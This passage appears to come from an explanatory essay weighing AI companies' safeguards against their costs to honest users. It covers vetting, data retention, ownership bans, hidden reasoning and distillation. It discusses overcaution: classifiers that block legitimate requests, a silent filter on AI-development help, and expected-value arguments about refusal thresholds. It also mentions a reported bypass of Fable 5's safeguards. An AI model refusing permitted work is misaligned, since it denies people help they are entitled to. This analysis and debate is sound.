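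Vetting also burdens honest users. Applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey, a digital key stored in a physical device, or return to the standard level of access. The requirement makes sense because accounts with looser safeguards are more attractive to thieves.

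Some customers also have to give up privacy. AI companies look for misuse by examining past conversations, so they are reluctant to give their most capable models to customers who want nothing stored. OpenAI warns that it may limit such customers' access to its permissive models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* notes that Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5. Anthropic later developed a system in which business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves.

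Access has also come slowly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organisations could use it, and most life scientists were still waiting for enrolment to open. A volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder than a bank to prove a professional need. Anthropic partly avoids this problem with Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Business customers can use it without joining the vetting programme because it provides a specific service rather than unrestricted use of the model.

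### Business given up to prevent copying and hostile use

AI companies also turn away customers for reasons unrelated to any particular prompt. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the companies operate. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's sales were then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. By comparison, Meta limited the revenue it would lose through the team that vetted advertisers to 0.15% of its total.

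The two decisions are not fully comparable, because Anthropic may protect its later sales by keeping its models from Chinese rivals. Anthropic also argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the company intends. Still, an ownership rule is a very crude filter. It shuts out a harmless game studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent, and a hostile buyer can get around it by lying about its owners. If enough hostile buyers lie, the rule could stop a larger share of honest customers than of hostile ones, as Google's weakest login questions did.

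Some safeguards are meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and that a copied model may reach the public without adequate safeguards. Distillation also lets a rival offer similar abilities without paying for the original research, which gives the seller a commercial reason to prevent it.

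Companies that limit what their models reveal also withhold useful information from honest developers. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text. It gave competitive advantage as one reason and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Developers who can't read the full reasoning have a harder time finding out why an answer went wrong.

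With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new developer accounts keep the record of the model's reasoning when they edit earlier parts of a conversation. Some honest developers had built software that depends on doing this. Anthropic has exempted existing accounts for now, but it plans to extend the rule to everyone with later models and expects this to affect a small number of customers. It has not estimated what it would cost those customers to rewrite their software.

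Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping people develop leading AI models. Anthropic justified it by the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole. Interconnects accepted the biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but consistent with the company's views, and considered the safeguard on AI development the damaging part of the release. Silicon Canals describes that safeguard as silent, whereas the other filters notify users when triggered. A researcher who doesn't know about a restriction may blame a bad result on the model or on their own idea.

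### Whether rare catastrophes justify many refusals

Anthropic's case for strictness rests on what the worst user could do. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Honest users also lost less than the complaints might suggest. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* notes that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, so the blocks only denied them an improvement.

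The tests measure what the model can do, not how often someone with the skill and intention to build a weapon will ask it for help, or whether its answer would determine if they succeed. The best threshold depends heavily on both. Suppose that refusing an honest request costs $10 and a successful attack would cost $10 billion. If answering a malicious request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling such an attack, the expected harm is $1 million, and the company should block any request more than 0.001% likely to be malicious. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected harm is $100, and the threshold rises to 9%. Nobody can measure such a small chance, so reasonable people can disagree widely about where to set the threshold for the same classifier.

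Critics of strict safeguards stress what defenders lose. OpenAI, which has safeguards of its own, says that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for security flaws. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm reported that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. A defender who cannot use the model leaves such flaws for somebody else to find. But attackers would also gain from the model, so these results support giving access to defenders more than giving it to everyone.

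The other complaint is that refusals drive people to models with weaker safeguards. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Their demand is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because the ban removed whole models, while a classifier blocks only some answers. It also reflects what experienced defenders expect rather than a count of users who switched.

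If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, refusing them prevents little harm, so the best threshold for refusing is higher. That argument is much stronger for ordinary hacking, where several companies' models are useful, than for the biological abilities that Anthropic believes only its own model had. Losses from most hacking are also smaller and easier to recover from. It is therefore consistent for a company to open vulnerability research to everyone while limiting advanced biology to vetted scientists, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

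The ban gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to be strict, since one known weakness had stopped all sales of its two best models for at least two weeks. When the models returned on July 1, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the classifier might also block more legitimate requests. A company that risks such a halt but no penalty for wrongful blocks will tend to be too strict, like a platform that has to pay only for missed scams.
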